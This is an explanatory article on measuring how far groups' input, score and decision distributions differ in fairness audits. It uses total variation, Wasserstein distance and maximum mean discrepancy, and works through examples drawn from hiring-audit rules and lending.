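# Measuring how far groups differ in fairness audits: total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

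## What a distance between two groups measures

In a fairness audit, an examiner checks whether a decision system, such as a program that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, treats groups of people differently. Some audits are voluntary, but the law requires others. Since 2023, for example, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year.

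The examiner divides people by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race. Each group has an input distribution, which is how often each combination of input features (such as income, years of experience and postcode) occurs among its members. It also has a score distribution, which is how often the model gives each score to its members. If the model applies the same rule to everybody, two groups' score distributions can differ only if their input distributions differ, though groups with different input distributions can still have the same score distribution.

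### Statistical parity

The usual yardstick for comparing groups is statistical parity, also called demographic parity: the condition that every group receives each outcome at the same rate. For a yes-or-no decision this is a single equation per pair of groups,

$$\Pr(\text{selected}\mid \text{group } a)=\Pr(\text{selected}\mid \text{group } b).$$

Many systems produce a score that is later turned into a decision. Parity is then a much stronger requirement, because the share of people scoring at least $z$ must be the same in both groups for every cut-off $z$, which means the two score distributions must be identical. Real groups almost never match exactly, so auditors allow some difference between the distributions and need a way to measure it.

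Parity is a condition on groups, and it can hold while individuals fare badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples. A firm can interview the right number of minority candidates but pick weak ones on purpose, to create a record of minority candidates doing poorly. An advertiser can show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other.

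Imposing parity can make a model worse. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, built a case in which a model predicts job candidates' skill from their college grades and age group. For candidates up to 40, skill equals the grade. For older candidates, it depends on work experience, which the model does not receive. The most accurate model gives every older candidate the same middling score. Under a parity constraint, older candidates' scores vary with their grades, which are unrelated to their skill, so a high salary for one of them is "tantamount to winning a lottery". A distance of zero between two groups' score distributions therefore shows that statistical parity holds, but not that the right people got the high scores.

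### Equal averages, different distributions

The simplest way to compare two groups is to compare one summary figure for each. For example, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires an auditor of a scoring tool to find the median score of the whole sample, then calculate each category's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one to get an impact ratio. In the rule's example, 54.3% of 92 men and 44.7% of 76 women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. An earlier draft would have had auditors compare average scores instead.

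Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that both versions of the rule can miss large differences. In one of their examples, both groups' scores follow a bell curve centred on 50, and only the spread differs. Because the averages and medians are equal, the impact ratio is exactly 1 under either version, however different the spreads. But if the standard deviations are 2 and 18 and an employer interviews only people who score above 60, about 29% of the widely spread group get an interview and practically nobody in the narrow group does. With a cut-off of 40, the narrow group has the advantage, since almost everyone in it passes and about 29% of the other group fail.

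Averages can hide this because gaps in opposite directions cancel. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) contains the exact relation. Write $S_a(t)$ for the share of group $a$ that scores above $t$. Then

$$\text{mean}_a-\text{mean}_b=\int \big(S_a(t)-S_b(t)\big)\,dt .$$

The gap between two groups' average scores is the sum, over all cut-offs, of the signed gaps in their pass rates. If a model favours one group at low cut-offs and the other at high ones, these gaps can cancel, making the averages equal even when parity holds at only one cut-off.

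The problem also occurs in real data. Filippi and colleagues obtained data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that scored people from 0 to 100 and split them at 50. They checked ten models for two protected attributes (gender and ethnicity), which gave 20 settings. They flagged any impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment practice. In four settings, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group, and in three of those only the ratio at the cut-off was below 0.8. Under one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. The ratio of average scores was 0.89, the highest of the three.

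Developers can also produce equal averages by training a model for them. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, trained a neural network on US census employment data with a penalty on the gap between men's and women's average predictions. The averages became almost equal, but the two distributions still had visibly different shapes. In a toy example from the same paper, four people in one group score 0.4 and one scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5, so both groups average 0.5.

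An auditor does not always need the whole distribution. When the cut-off is known and fixed, Filippi and colleagues themselves recommend treating the problem as a yes-or-no one and comparing pass rates there. But a college will change its threshold when it has more applicants one year than the next, and an auditor often sees a model before anyone has set a threshold. In those cases the auditor needs to compare full distributions, and a single number for the distance between them is easier to put in a regulation or track over time than a curve for each group. An auditor can also use this number to rank pairs of groups by how far apart they are. For predictions on income data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists a Wasserstein distance of 0.256 between the groups labelled Asian and Other, and 0.143 between Other and Black.

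*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares 118 methods for measuring how similar two datasets are, excluding those based only on means or only on spread. Total variation (TV), the Wasserstein distance (W1) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are all included, and they have a common form.

### Test functions

To compare two groups, statisticians use a test function $f$, which assigns a number to every individual or to every score. They average $f$ over each group and record the gap between the two averages.

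The summary figures above come from test functions. With $f(x)=x$, the gap is the difference in average scores. If $f(x)$ is 1 for scores above the median and 0 otherwise, the gap is the difference in scoring rates. New York's rule is based on the ratio of the two groups' averages of this function. In the toy case of Han and colleagues, $f(x)=x$ gives a gap of 0. A function that is 1 from 0.45 upwards and 0 below averages 0.2 in the first group and 1 in the second, so its gap is 0.8. A function that is 1 at exactly 0.5 and 0 elsewhere gives a gap of 1.

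An auditor who settles on one test function in advance is betting on where the groups differ. The alternative is to fix a whole class of test functions, $\mathcal F$, and report the largest gap that any of them produces:

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P}[f(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}[f(x)]\,\Big| .$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two groups' distributions, $\mathbb E$ is an average, and $\sup$ is the largest value over the class. A distance of this form is called an integral probability metric.

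The class of functions needs some limit, because otherwise the gap can be made as large as we like. If $f$ gives a gap of 0.1, then $1000f$ gives a gap of 100. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that if the class contains every function, the distance is zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others, so it can't measure how far apart two groups are. TV, W1 and MMD each limit the class in a different way.

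For TV, the class is all functions with values in $[0,1]$. These include every yes-or-no rule and every rule that gives each person a probability of approval. Such a function may jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical incomes, so TV does not depend on how far apart two values are. In the toy case, TV is 1, its maximum, because the two groups have no score in common.

Published total variation (TV) figures use different scales. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions run from $-1$ to $1$, which gives values twice as large as those on the 0-to-1 scale. Rychener and colleagues define TV on the 0-to-1 scale but list the $-1$-to-$1$ class of functions for it, which gives twice the value of their definition.

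W1 limits how steep the functions can be, but not how large their values can get. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. For instance, a rule that adds one percentage point to the chance of a loan for every extra thousand of income has a Lipschitz constant of 0.01 per thousand. W1 uses all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so someone must first choose a distance between individuals, known as the ground metric.

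In the toy case, everyone in the second group scores 0.5. Under the limit, a function's value at any score can differ from its value at 0.5 by at most that score's distance from 0.5. The gap between the function's averages over the two groups therefore cannot exceed the first group's average distance from 0.5, which is $(0.1+0.1+0.1+0.1+0.4)/5=0.16$. The function $f(x)=|x-0.5|$ reaches that bound, so W1 is 0.16, while TV for the same eleven people is 1.

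MMD needs a kernel, a function that scores how alike two individuals are. A common choice is a bell-shaped curve, highest when the two are identical and falling as they become less alike. Sums of these curves, centred on different individuals and given positive or negative weights, form a space of smooth functions. A function's norm measures its size, and grows when the function gets taller or wiggles more. The class for MMD is all functions in this space with norm at most 1.

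| Distance | Test functions in the class | What the limit restrains |
|---|---|---|
| TV | values between 0 and 1 | height |
| W1 | Lipschitz constant at most 1 | steepness |
| MMD | norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space | height and wiggliness together |

Rychener and colleagues interpret these classes in terms of people's preferences. Suppose the score sets a salary, and let $f$ describe how much satisfaction a person gets from each salary. If you judged the model before birth, without knowing your group or your tastes, a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ would mean that, for any tastes in the class, your expected satisfaction differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two groups. In this interpretation, the choice of distance determines whose preferences count. Under W1, a small raise can only slightly change anyone's satisfaction, whereas under TV it can greatly change the satisfaction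 of someone who needs a particular sum.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues connect the same formula to classification. The test function that produces the largest gap is also the best function in its class for guessing which group a person comes from, under a suitable measure of error. So a large distance means that some function in the class separates the groups well.

All three distances are zero when two distributions are identical. Rychener and colleagues add that they are zero only then, so all three define perfect parity in the same way. For MMD, whether this holds depends on the kernel. With the kernel $k(x,y)=xy$, the function space contains only straight lines through the origin, so MMD equals the gap in averages and misses any difference that leaves the averages equal. Away from zero, the distances can differ sharply, as 1 and 0.16 do in the toy case, and they can rank pairs of groups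 in opposite orders.

### The running example

The distances can be compared on the same three groups. The table gives the share of each group at each yearly income, which can only be 20, 40, 60 or 80 thousand.

| Yearly income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Group C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |

Group B is the mirror image of group A. Group C is group A with every income of 80 lowered to 60. These are input distributions with income as the only feature, and the shares are exact, so there is no sampling error. Later sections compute TV, W1 and MMD on these groups.

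## Choosing which distributions to compare

An auditor can compare the groups' inputs, the scores a model gives them, or the decisions made from those scores, and the results can differ. The three groups in the running example already differ in income, which is an input. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least 60 thousand a year. Groups A and C have different income distributions, because 40% of group A earn 80 thousand and nobody in group C does. But the lender approves 70% of group A, 70% of group C and 30% of group B.

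### Inputs

An auditor can compare inputs before anyone has built a model. The result shows how much information a model would have to tell the groups apart, but not whether any model discriminates. Group B may earn less because employers underpaid its members, or because banks refused for decades to lend in their neighbourhoods. It may only seem to earn less because its members do more cash work and the lender's form counts only payroll wages. Or the data may come from a branch in a poor district, where the group's richer members don't live.

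These causes still matter for what a model does later. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a credit model that raises overall profit but refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data contain past refusals to lend. But a model can also make no use of a difference between groups in its inputs. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 people with three features. Only one feature was related to the protected attribute, and the outcome depended on the other two. A classifier given all three features could predict people's groups better than chance, which Mougan and colleagues count as a false alarm because the related feature had no effect on the outcome.

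With several features, W1 between input distributions also depends on the ground metric, which someone has to choose. For example, they must decide how much income counts the same as one year of work experience.

### Who is in the sample

A lender's records contain only people who applied. Dwork and colleagues describe how a hostile company could exploit this. Suppose the company advertises one loan to people with high credit scores and a less generous one to people with low scores, and nearly all members of a group it dislikes have low scores. If it replaces the second advertisement with an offensive one, it loses almost all its business with that group but keeps most of its business with everyone else. Most of the group's members are then missing from the applicant data.

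Who applies can have a large effect on a measured gap. Suppose that nobody in group B who earns 20 thousand applies for the loan. Half of the remaining members earn at least 60 thousand, so group B's approval rate rises from 30% to 50%. Its gap with group A falls from 40 percentage points to 20, although the lender's rule and everyone's income are unchanged.

A sample from the general public would show the 40-point gap, but would include people who never wanted a loan. Both samples are valid, but a sample of applicants measures how the lender treats them, while a public sample measures how its rule would affect the population. An audit report should state which sample it used and who picked the records, since a company that chooses its own sample can leave out a month or product that makes it look bad.

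### Decisions and the probabilities behind them

Comparing final decisions shows what happened to people under the cut-off in use. For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the gap in approval rates. For decisions with more outcomes, such as which of ten credit cards a website offers, Dwork and colleagues define parity "up to bias ε" as a TV of at most ε between the two groups' outcome distributions. The two groups' chances of being offered one of any given set of cards, such as the three cheapest, then differ by at most ε.

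Two groups can have equal acceptance rates even when they are selected in very different ways. *Everything is Relative* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown, 2021) describes a fictional Blue College that takes students from two secondary schools. Every applicant from School A, an expensive private school, has a 25% chance of admission, whatever their grades. School B is a public school, and the college admits only the top quarter of its class by grades. Both schools have an acceptance rate of 25%, so the impact ratio is 1, the best possible value.

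When they simulated several years of admissions, the ratio could look fair or unfair in a single year, but over time it settled at 1. The Wasserstein distance stayed above zero throughout. This worked because Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues computed the distance on each applicant's probability of admission. On the final decisions, where a quarter of each school gets a yes, every distance would be zero. The probabilities are 0.25 for everyone at School A, and either 0 or 1 at School B. To turn one distribution into the other, three quarters of the probability has to move by 0.25 and one quarter by 0.75, which gives

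$$W_1 = 0.75\times 0.25+0.25\times 0.75=0.375 .$$

They used W2, a variant that squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root. An auditor given only a list of who got in, without probabilities or grades, could not find this difference.

We also can't tell from the distance which students have reason to complain. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point to the bottom three quarters of School B, who have no chance. But the best students at School A could complain too, since their grades don't count.

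Blue College is an unusual audit case because it applies a different policy to each school. Auditors more often compare one policy's results for two populations. They can use the same calculation to compare two policies applied to one population, which shows how much changing the policy would alter people's chances.

### Strong demographic parity

Scores avoid much of this trouble, because an auditor can compare them without knowing the cut-off. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, use the name strong demographic parity for parity at every cut-off. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that W1 is the gap in pass rates, averaged over all cut-offs:

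$$W_1=\int_0^1 \big|S_a(t)-S_b(t)\big|\,dt ,$$

where $S_a(t)$ is again the share of group $a$ that scores above $t$. The formula for the gap between average scores was the same except for the absolute value. With the absolute value, gaps in opposite directions can no longer cancel.

In the running example, suppose the lender's model gives applicants with incomes of 20, 40, 60 and 80 thousand scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table shows the share of each group that scores above the cut-off.

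| Cut-off | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just under 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| from 1/3 to just under 2/3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| from 2/3 to just under 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each row covers a third of the possible cut-offs, so W1 is the average of the three gaps. The gaps between groups A and B are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which gives a W1 of 0.33. W1 is 0.13 for A and C, and 0.27 for B and C. Group C is ahead of group B at low and middle cut-offs but behind at high ones. These gaps partly cancel in the average scores, which differ by only 0.2.

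Jiang and colleagues give W1 another meaning that is useful in an audit. It is the share of one group whose decisions would change, averaged over all cut-offs, if that group's scores were shifted as little as possible to match the other group's.

Both readings treat every cut-off as equally likely, which is a strong assumption. Groups A and C differ only at the top of the score range. A lender who sets a cut-off of 0.8 approves 40% of group A and nobody in group C, but the average gap in pass rates over all cut-offs is only 0.13. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) lists two other measures of strong parity, TV and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap in pass rates at any single cut-off. For A and C, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.4. An auditor who knows only that the cut-off will be high would do better to restrict the average to the plausible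 range.

### Explanations

Two groups can have the same score distribution for different reasons. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features. In one group the first feature is high and the second is low, and in the other group it is the reverse. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so strong parity holds.

To detect such cases, Mougan and colleagues compare explanations of the scores across groups. They use Shapley values, which split the difference between a person's score and the average score into one contribution per feature. A model satisfies what they call equal treatment if the contributions have the same joint distribution in every group. Since a person's score is the average score plus their contributions, equal treatment implies strong parity, but the example shows that strong parity does not imply equal treatment.

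Their test uses a second classifier, the inspector, to predict a person's group from the contributions. They report its AUC, the chance that it rates a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They ran the test on four prediction tasks with US census data, for pairs of racial groups, and also measured the scores alone. Each number is an average over 100 random samples of the data. (The 2026 thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints this work as a chapter, and its figures come from here.)

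| Task | Groups | AUC from explanations | AUC from scores | Wasserstein distance between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, Other | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.256 |
| Income | Black, Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 | 0.023 |
| Employment | Other, Black | 0.744 | 0.524 | 0.036 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 | 0.010 |

Mougan and colleagues count a Wasserstein distance below 0.05 as no violation of parity. Only the first row is a violation by that standard, but the inspector can tell the groups apart in all four. For income, the two approaches identify broadly the same pairs as far apart. For employment they differ, as Other and Black have the highest AUC from explanations of any pair but the second-smallest distance between scores.

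The thesis overstates its result when it says that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". In the two-feature example, the model applies the same sum to everybody, and the explanations differ only because the inputs do. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's contribution is its difference from its average multiplied by the model's weight on it. Comparing explanations therefore amounts to comparing inputs, with the features the model ignores left out and the rest scaled by how much the model uses them. This is better than comparing raw inputs, and it would have avoided the false alarm in the simulation, but the input differences it detects can still have innocent causes.

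The inspector also receives a number for every feature, whereas a comparison of scores uses only one total. Its AUC should therefore usually be higher, which makes the size of the difference between the two columns hard to interpret. Explanations are most useful for finding where a difference comes from. In the income data, education revealed the most about people's groups, and hours worked revealed less.

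### People alike in a legitimate feature

Whether that finding is a problem depends on whether education is an acceptable reason for a high score. An auditor who thinks it is can limit the comparison to people with the same education. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, use the term "conditional demographic disparity" for a model's failure to treat such people alike. Conditional demographic parity requires all groups to have the same score distribution at each level of a chosen legitimate feature.

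Their example is a lender that approves half of its male applicants and half of its female ones.

| Income level | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At every income level, women's approval rate is 20 points lower than men's. The overall rates are equal only because the female applicants have higher incomes. If the lender gave women the same rates as men at each level, it would approve 70% of women and 50% of men. So a lender that treats men and women with the same income alike fails statistical parity here, and an auditor has to decide whether the overall comparison or the comparison within income levels matters more.

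This produces a distance for each level, and the auditor will often want one number. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. If $D(\ell)$ is the distance at level $\ell$ and the weights $q(\ell)$ add up to 1, Ghassemi and colleagues define

$$\text{CDD}_p=\Big(\sum_\ell q(\ell)\,D(\ell)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary weighted average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest distance at any level. In the loan example every level has a distance of 0.2, so the weights make no difference. But suppose the lender closed the gap at the low and medium levels only. With the men's shares as weights, the average is 0.02, because few men have high incomes. With the women's shares it is 0.12. The women's shares seem the better choice if the question is how many women the lender's practice affects. An auditor should choose the weights before seeing the results.

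Ghassemi and colleagues also propose a nested Wasserstein distance, which is a transport problem over the income levels. The transport cost between men and women at the same level is the distance between their score distributions, and the cost across levels is infinite. In the loan example the nested distance is therefore infinite, because men and women are spread differently over the levels and some probability has to change level. For training models, they use a large but finite cost for changing level. This works as a penalty, but the result also reflects how much the groups' incomes differ, and would be above zero even for a lender that approved men and women at identical rates at each level. The weighted average is easier to interpret for reporting.

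Neither method helps with choosing the legitimate feature, which Ghassemi and colleagues leave to the user. This choice matters because if women earn less due to employer discrimination, comparing women with men on the same income treats the effect of that discrimination as legitimate. People disagree about causes, and this can have a large effect on an audit. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) modelled two decision-makers who assess the same loan applicants from a German dataset using causal models that differ by a single link. The gap between the groups' approval rates was 0.594 for one decision-maker and 0.170 for the other, and they disagreed on 21.7% of the loans.

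Comparing groups at each level of a feature requires several people from each group at that level. A continuous feature such as income therefore has to be divided into bands, and narrow bands contain few people.

### Three objections to statistical parity

Parity can hold while people still have reason to complain, as in the loan example. Dwork and colleagues give three other examples, two of which involve a company acting in bad faith. In what they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm deliberately interviews weak minority candidates. An auditor can detect this by comparing the qualifications of the people selected from each group. In subset targeting, an advertiser picks uninterested people in one group. The auditor can compare people who are equally likely to want the product, or look at clicks, which will differ between the groups even if exposure doesn't.

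In their other example, reduced utility, the organisation does not act in bad faith. Suppose that in one group's culture the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the other group's culture the reverse is true. An organisation that doesn't know this looks for talented people by recruiting economists. It can select equal shares of both groups and still get the less talented people from the first. Comparing people who share a legitimate feature would not reveal the problem if that feature is an economics degree, because the degree is a sign of talent in only one group. Comparing explanations would not reveal it either if the model gives the degree the same credit in both groups and equal shares hold it. The organisation makes the mistake because it ignores group membership. To find the mistake, the auditor would need a separate measure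 of talent.

Kim and colleagues found that models trained only to satisfy group parity on real benchmark datasets could be unfair on subsets of the groups, without anyone intending it. Checking every subset is difficult, partly because subsets overlap and many are small.

### More than two groups

Most protected attributes have more than two values, so an auditor has to decide which groups to compare. Five groups make ten pairs, but Mougan and colleagues list nine for each of their census tasks. They have no row for White and Asian, so a reader can't tell how far apart those two groups are.

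One alternative is to compare each group's scores with the whole population's, as Mougan and colleagues do in their parity measure. But the population includes the group, which shrinks the distance. For any integral probability metric, if a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, its distance from everyone is $1-s$ times its distance from the rest. If a group has 80% of the applicants, its distance from everyone is therefore a fifth of its distance from the other 20%. Comparing each group with the rest avoids this, though "the rest" may mix a favoured group with a disadvantaged one.

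An auditor who compares all pairs needs to combine the results. In the running example, with the scores from the table of cut-offs, the largest W1 is 0.33, between groups A and B, and the average over the three pairs is 0.24. Jiang and colleagues add up the distances over all pairs, but this total grows with the number of groups, so it can't be compared between audits with different numbers of groups. Using the largest distance keeps the worst-off pair from being hidden by an average, but with many small groups the largest is often the one that sampling error has inflated most. Álvarez, who faced the same choice when combining distances over several hypothetical scenarios, calls it "normative" because the mean describes the average case and the maximum describes the worst.

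Another option is to measure each group's distance from a common reference, the barycenter. Jiang and colleagues define this as the distribution with the smallest average W1 distance to the groups, weighted by group size. They also repair models by moving every group's scores to the barycenter, which achieves strong parity while changing the fewest decisions, on average over cut-offs.

The barycenter is easy to find for scores, because at each cut-off its pass rate is the weighted median of the groups' pass rates. If groups A, B and C are equally large, the barycenter's pass rates in the three rows of the table are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. Group A is at a distance of 0.10 from it, group B at 0.23 and group C at 0.03. This gives an auditor one number per group instead of one per pair, so an audit of ten groups produces 10 numbers instead of 45.

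But if the groups are weighted by size and group A makes up more than half of the applicants, the weighted median is always group A's own pass rate. The barycenter is then group A's distribution, so group A's distance is zero and every other group is measured by its distance from group A. An auditor who doesn't want the majority to serve as the standard should give the groups equal weights.

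## Computing total variation

Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event is any set of values, such as "an income of 60 thousand or more" or "an income of exactly 20 or 80 thousand". With $P$ and $Q$ as the two groups' distributions,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{E}\,\big|P(E)-Q(E)\big| .$$

Four possible incomes make 16 events and ten make 1,024, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. A second formula needs only one subtraction per value:

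$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x \big|p(x)-q(x)\big| ,$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the two groups' shares at the value $x$. For the running example, the table gives the differences at each income.

| Yearly income (thousands) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A minus group B | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Group A minus group C | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Group B minus group C | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

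The two formulas agree because each group's shares add up to 1, so the differences in a row add up to 0. The positive differences therefore have the same total as the negative ones in absolute value, and that total is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is also the largest gap any event can have, since the gap is largest for the event made up of exactly the values where the first group's share is higher.

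For groups A and B, that event is an income of 60 thousand or more, which covers 70% of group A and 30% of group B. For groups A and C, it is an income of 80 thousand, which covers 40% of group A and nobody in group C. For groups B and C, it is an income of exactly 60 thousand, which covers 20% of group B and 70% of group C. A lender would have to approve people who earn 60 thousand and refuse those who earn 80 thousand to produce that gap of 0.5. An ordinary income cut-off produces a gap of at most 0.4.

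TV is also the smallest share of one group whose values would have to change for the two groups to have the same distribution. At least 40% of group A's members would need a different income for its income distribution to match group B's.

### Samples and bins

An auditor usually has only a sample from each group. Putting the sample shares into the second formula works for a feature with few values, such as type of housing, but not for a continuous one. If a lender records incomes to the cent, two samples may have no income in common. The estimate is then 1, even if both samples come from the same group, because the event "the income is one of those in the first sample" covers all of the first sample and none of the second.

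Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that collecting more data doesn't help. They also cite a proof that no method of estimating a distribution from a sample works in every case. For any method, there is some distribution for which the estimate of at least one event's probability is wrong by more than 0.25, however large the sample.

The usual remedy is to sort the values into bins and compare the share of each group that falls in each bin. The result then depends on how the bins are chosen, as two ways of merging the four incomes show.

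| Bins (thousands) | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 separately | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 20–40 and 60–80 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 20–60 and 80 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Groups A and C are identical with the first pair of wide bins but further apart than any other two groups with the second. Merging values can never raise the true TV, because any event defined on the merged values could already be defined on the original ones. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, state this for any function of the data, so it also covers leaving out a feature or replacing all the features with a score.

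Narrow bins cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Suppose an auditor draws two samples of 1,000 people from the same group, so that the true TV is 0, and sorts them into equally common income bins. The estimate will average about 0.05 with 10 bins, 0.18 with 100 and 0.52 with 1,000. To see how much of an estimate comes from the bins, the auditor can split one group in half at random and compute TV between the halves. The auditor should fix the bins before anyone sees the results, ideally with edges at cut-offs that the lender uses or might use.

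### Guessing a person's group

TV also determines how well anyone can guess a person's group from the data, as measured by the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates. The ordinary error rate is misleading when one group is much larger. If 90% of applicants belong to group A, someone who always guesses "group A" is wrong only 10% of the time but has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

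Every guessing rule amounts to choosing an event $E$ and guessing the first group for the people inside it. The rule is wrong about members of the first group outside $E$ and members of the second group inside it, so its balanced error is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-P(E))+Q(E)\big]=\tfrac12\big[1-(P(E)-Q(E))\big].$$

The error is smallest when the gap is largest, and the largest gap is TV. The best possible guesser therefore has a balanced error of $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) prove in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*. For groups A and B this is 0.3. The best rule guesses "group A" for incomes of 60 thousand or more and is wrong about 30% of each group. For groups A and C the error is also 0.3. Guessing "group A" only at 80 thousand achieves this error, but is wrong about 60% of group A and nobody in group C.

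Extra features can only help the guesser, so TV tends towards 1 as an auditor adds them. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other have some yes-or-no feature, TV is 0.1. With 11 such features, all independent, TV is 0.27. With 101 it is 0.69, and with 1,001 it is above 0.99. So a TV close to 1 is unsurprising on a dataset with many columns, and is weak evidence about a model that uses only a few of them. Comparing scores, or only the features the model uses, avoids the problem.

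An auditor can also turn the identity around and use a trained classifier to learn about TV. The classifier learns to predict people's group, and the auditor then tests it on people who were not in the training data. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the shares of each group that it classifies correctly, TV is at least $A_0+A_1-1$. Michel and Näf subtract a margin for sampling error, which gives the estimate

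$$\hat A_0+\hat A_1-1-q\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat A_0(1-\hat A_0)}{m}+\frac{\hat A_1(1-\hat A_1)}{n}} ,$$

where the hats mark shares in the test data, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of people tested, and $q$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If a classifier is right about 65% of 500 people in one group and 70% of 500 in the other, the first part is 0.35 and the margin is 0.05. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that TV is at least 0.30.

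Most classifiers produce a probability and guess whichever group is more likely, which means a cut-off of 0.5. Michel and Näf show that this cut-off can miss a real difference. They simulated two distributions with 12 features, where 1% of the second distribution came from a separate cluster and the rest matched the first. They used a random forest classifier to sort 10,000 points from each. At a cut-off of 0.5, it classified 5,121 and 4,850 correctly, so the two accuracies summed to slightly less than 1 and the lower bound on total variation was zero. At a cut-off of 0.7, it assigned only 88 points to the second distribution, and 75 of those came from it. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times.

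At the lower cut-off, the forest was dividing the matching 99% roughly at random, and the resulting noise was nearly as large as the true TV of just under 0.01. The same could happen in an audit if a small part of one group differs sharply from everyone else. An auditor who tries many cut-offs and reports the best result will overstate TV. Michel and Näf provide a second, more complicated bound that accounts for trying many cut-offs.

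Some audits report only the classifier's AUC, which also gives a lower bound on TV. At any cut-off, the shares of the two groups above it differ by at most TV, so TV is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$. For income predictions, Mougan and colleagues found an AUC of 0.794 between the groups labelled Asian and Other. Ignoring sampling error, this implies a TV of at least 0.36 between the two groups' explanations.

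All of these are lower bounds on total variation. A classifier can show that two groups are far apart, but it can't show that they are close, because a poor classifier gives a low bound even when the groups differ a lot.

### The four-fifths rule

This limitation matters for a proposal to tie TV to US discrimination law. A selection process has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but has much worse results for one group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court stopped an employer from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas, which were largely correlated with race. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) used the four-fifths rule as a mathematical definition of disparate impact. They wanted to let an auditor certify a dataset without seeing the decision rule, by guaranteeing that no decision rule based on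 the dataset could break the four-fifths rule.

They did this by treating a selection decision as a guess about group membership. Suppose a rule selects a share $a$ of the minority and $b$ of the majority. If it fails the four-fifths test, $a$ is at most $0.8b$, so $b$ exceeds $a$ by at least $a/4$. Someone who guesses "majority" for everyone selected and "minority" for everyone else then has a balanced error of at most $\tfrac12-\tfrac a8$. So if even the best classifier has a larger error than that, no rule that selects a share $a$ of the minority can fail. del Barrio and colleagues express the same link through TV. Since $b$ can exceed $a$ by at most TV,

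$$\frac{a}{b}\;\ge\;\frac{a}{a+\mathrm{TV}} .$$

A lender who approves 30% of group B could have an impact ratio between groups A and B as low as $0.3/0.7=0.43$. The lender in the running example, who approves everyone earning at least 60 thousand, has exactly this ratio because approval is the event that attains TV.

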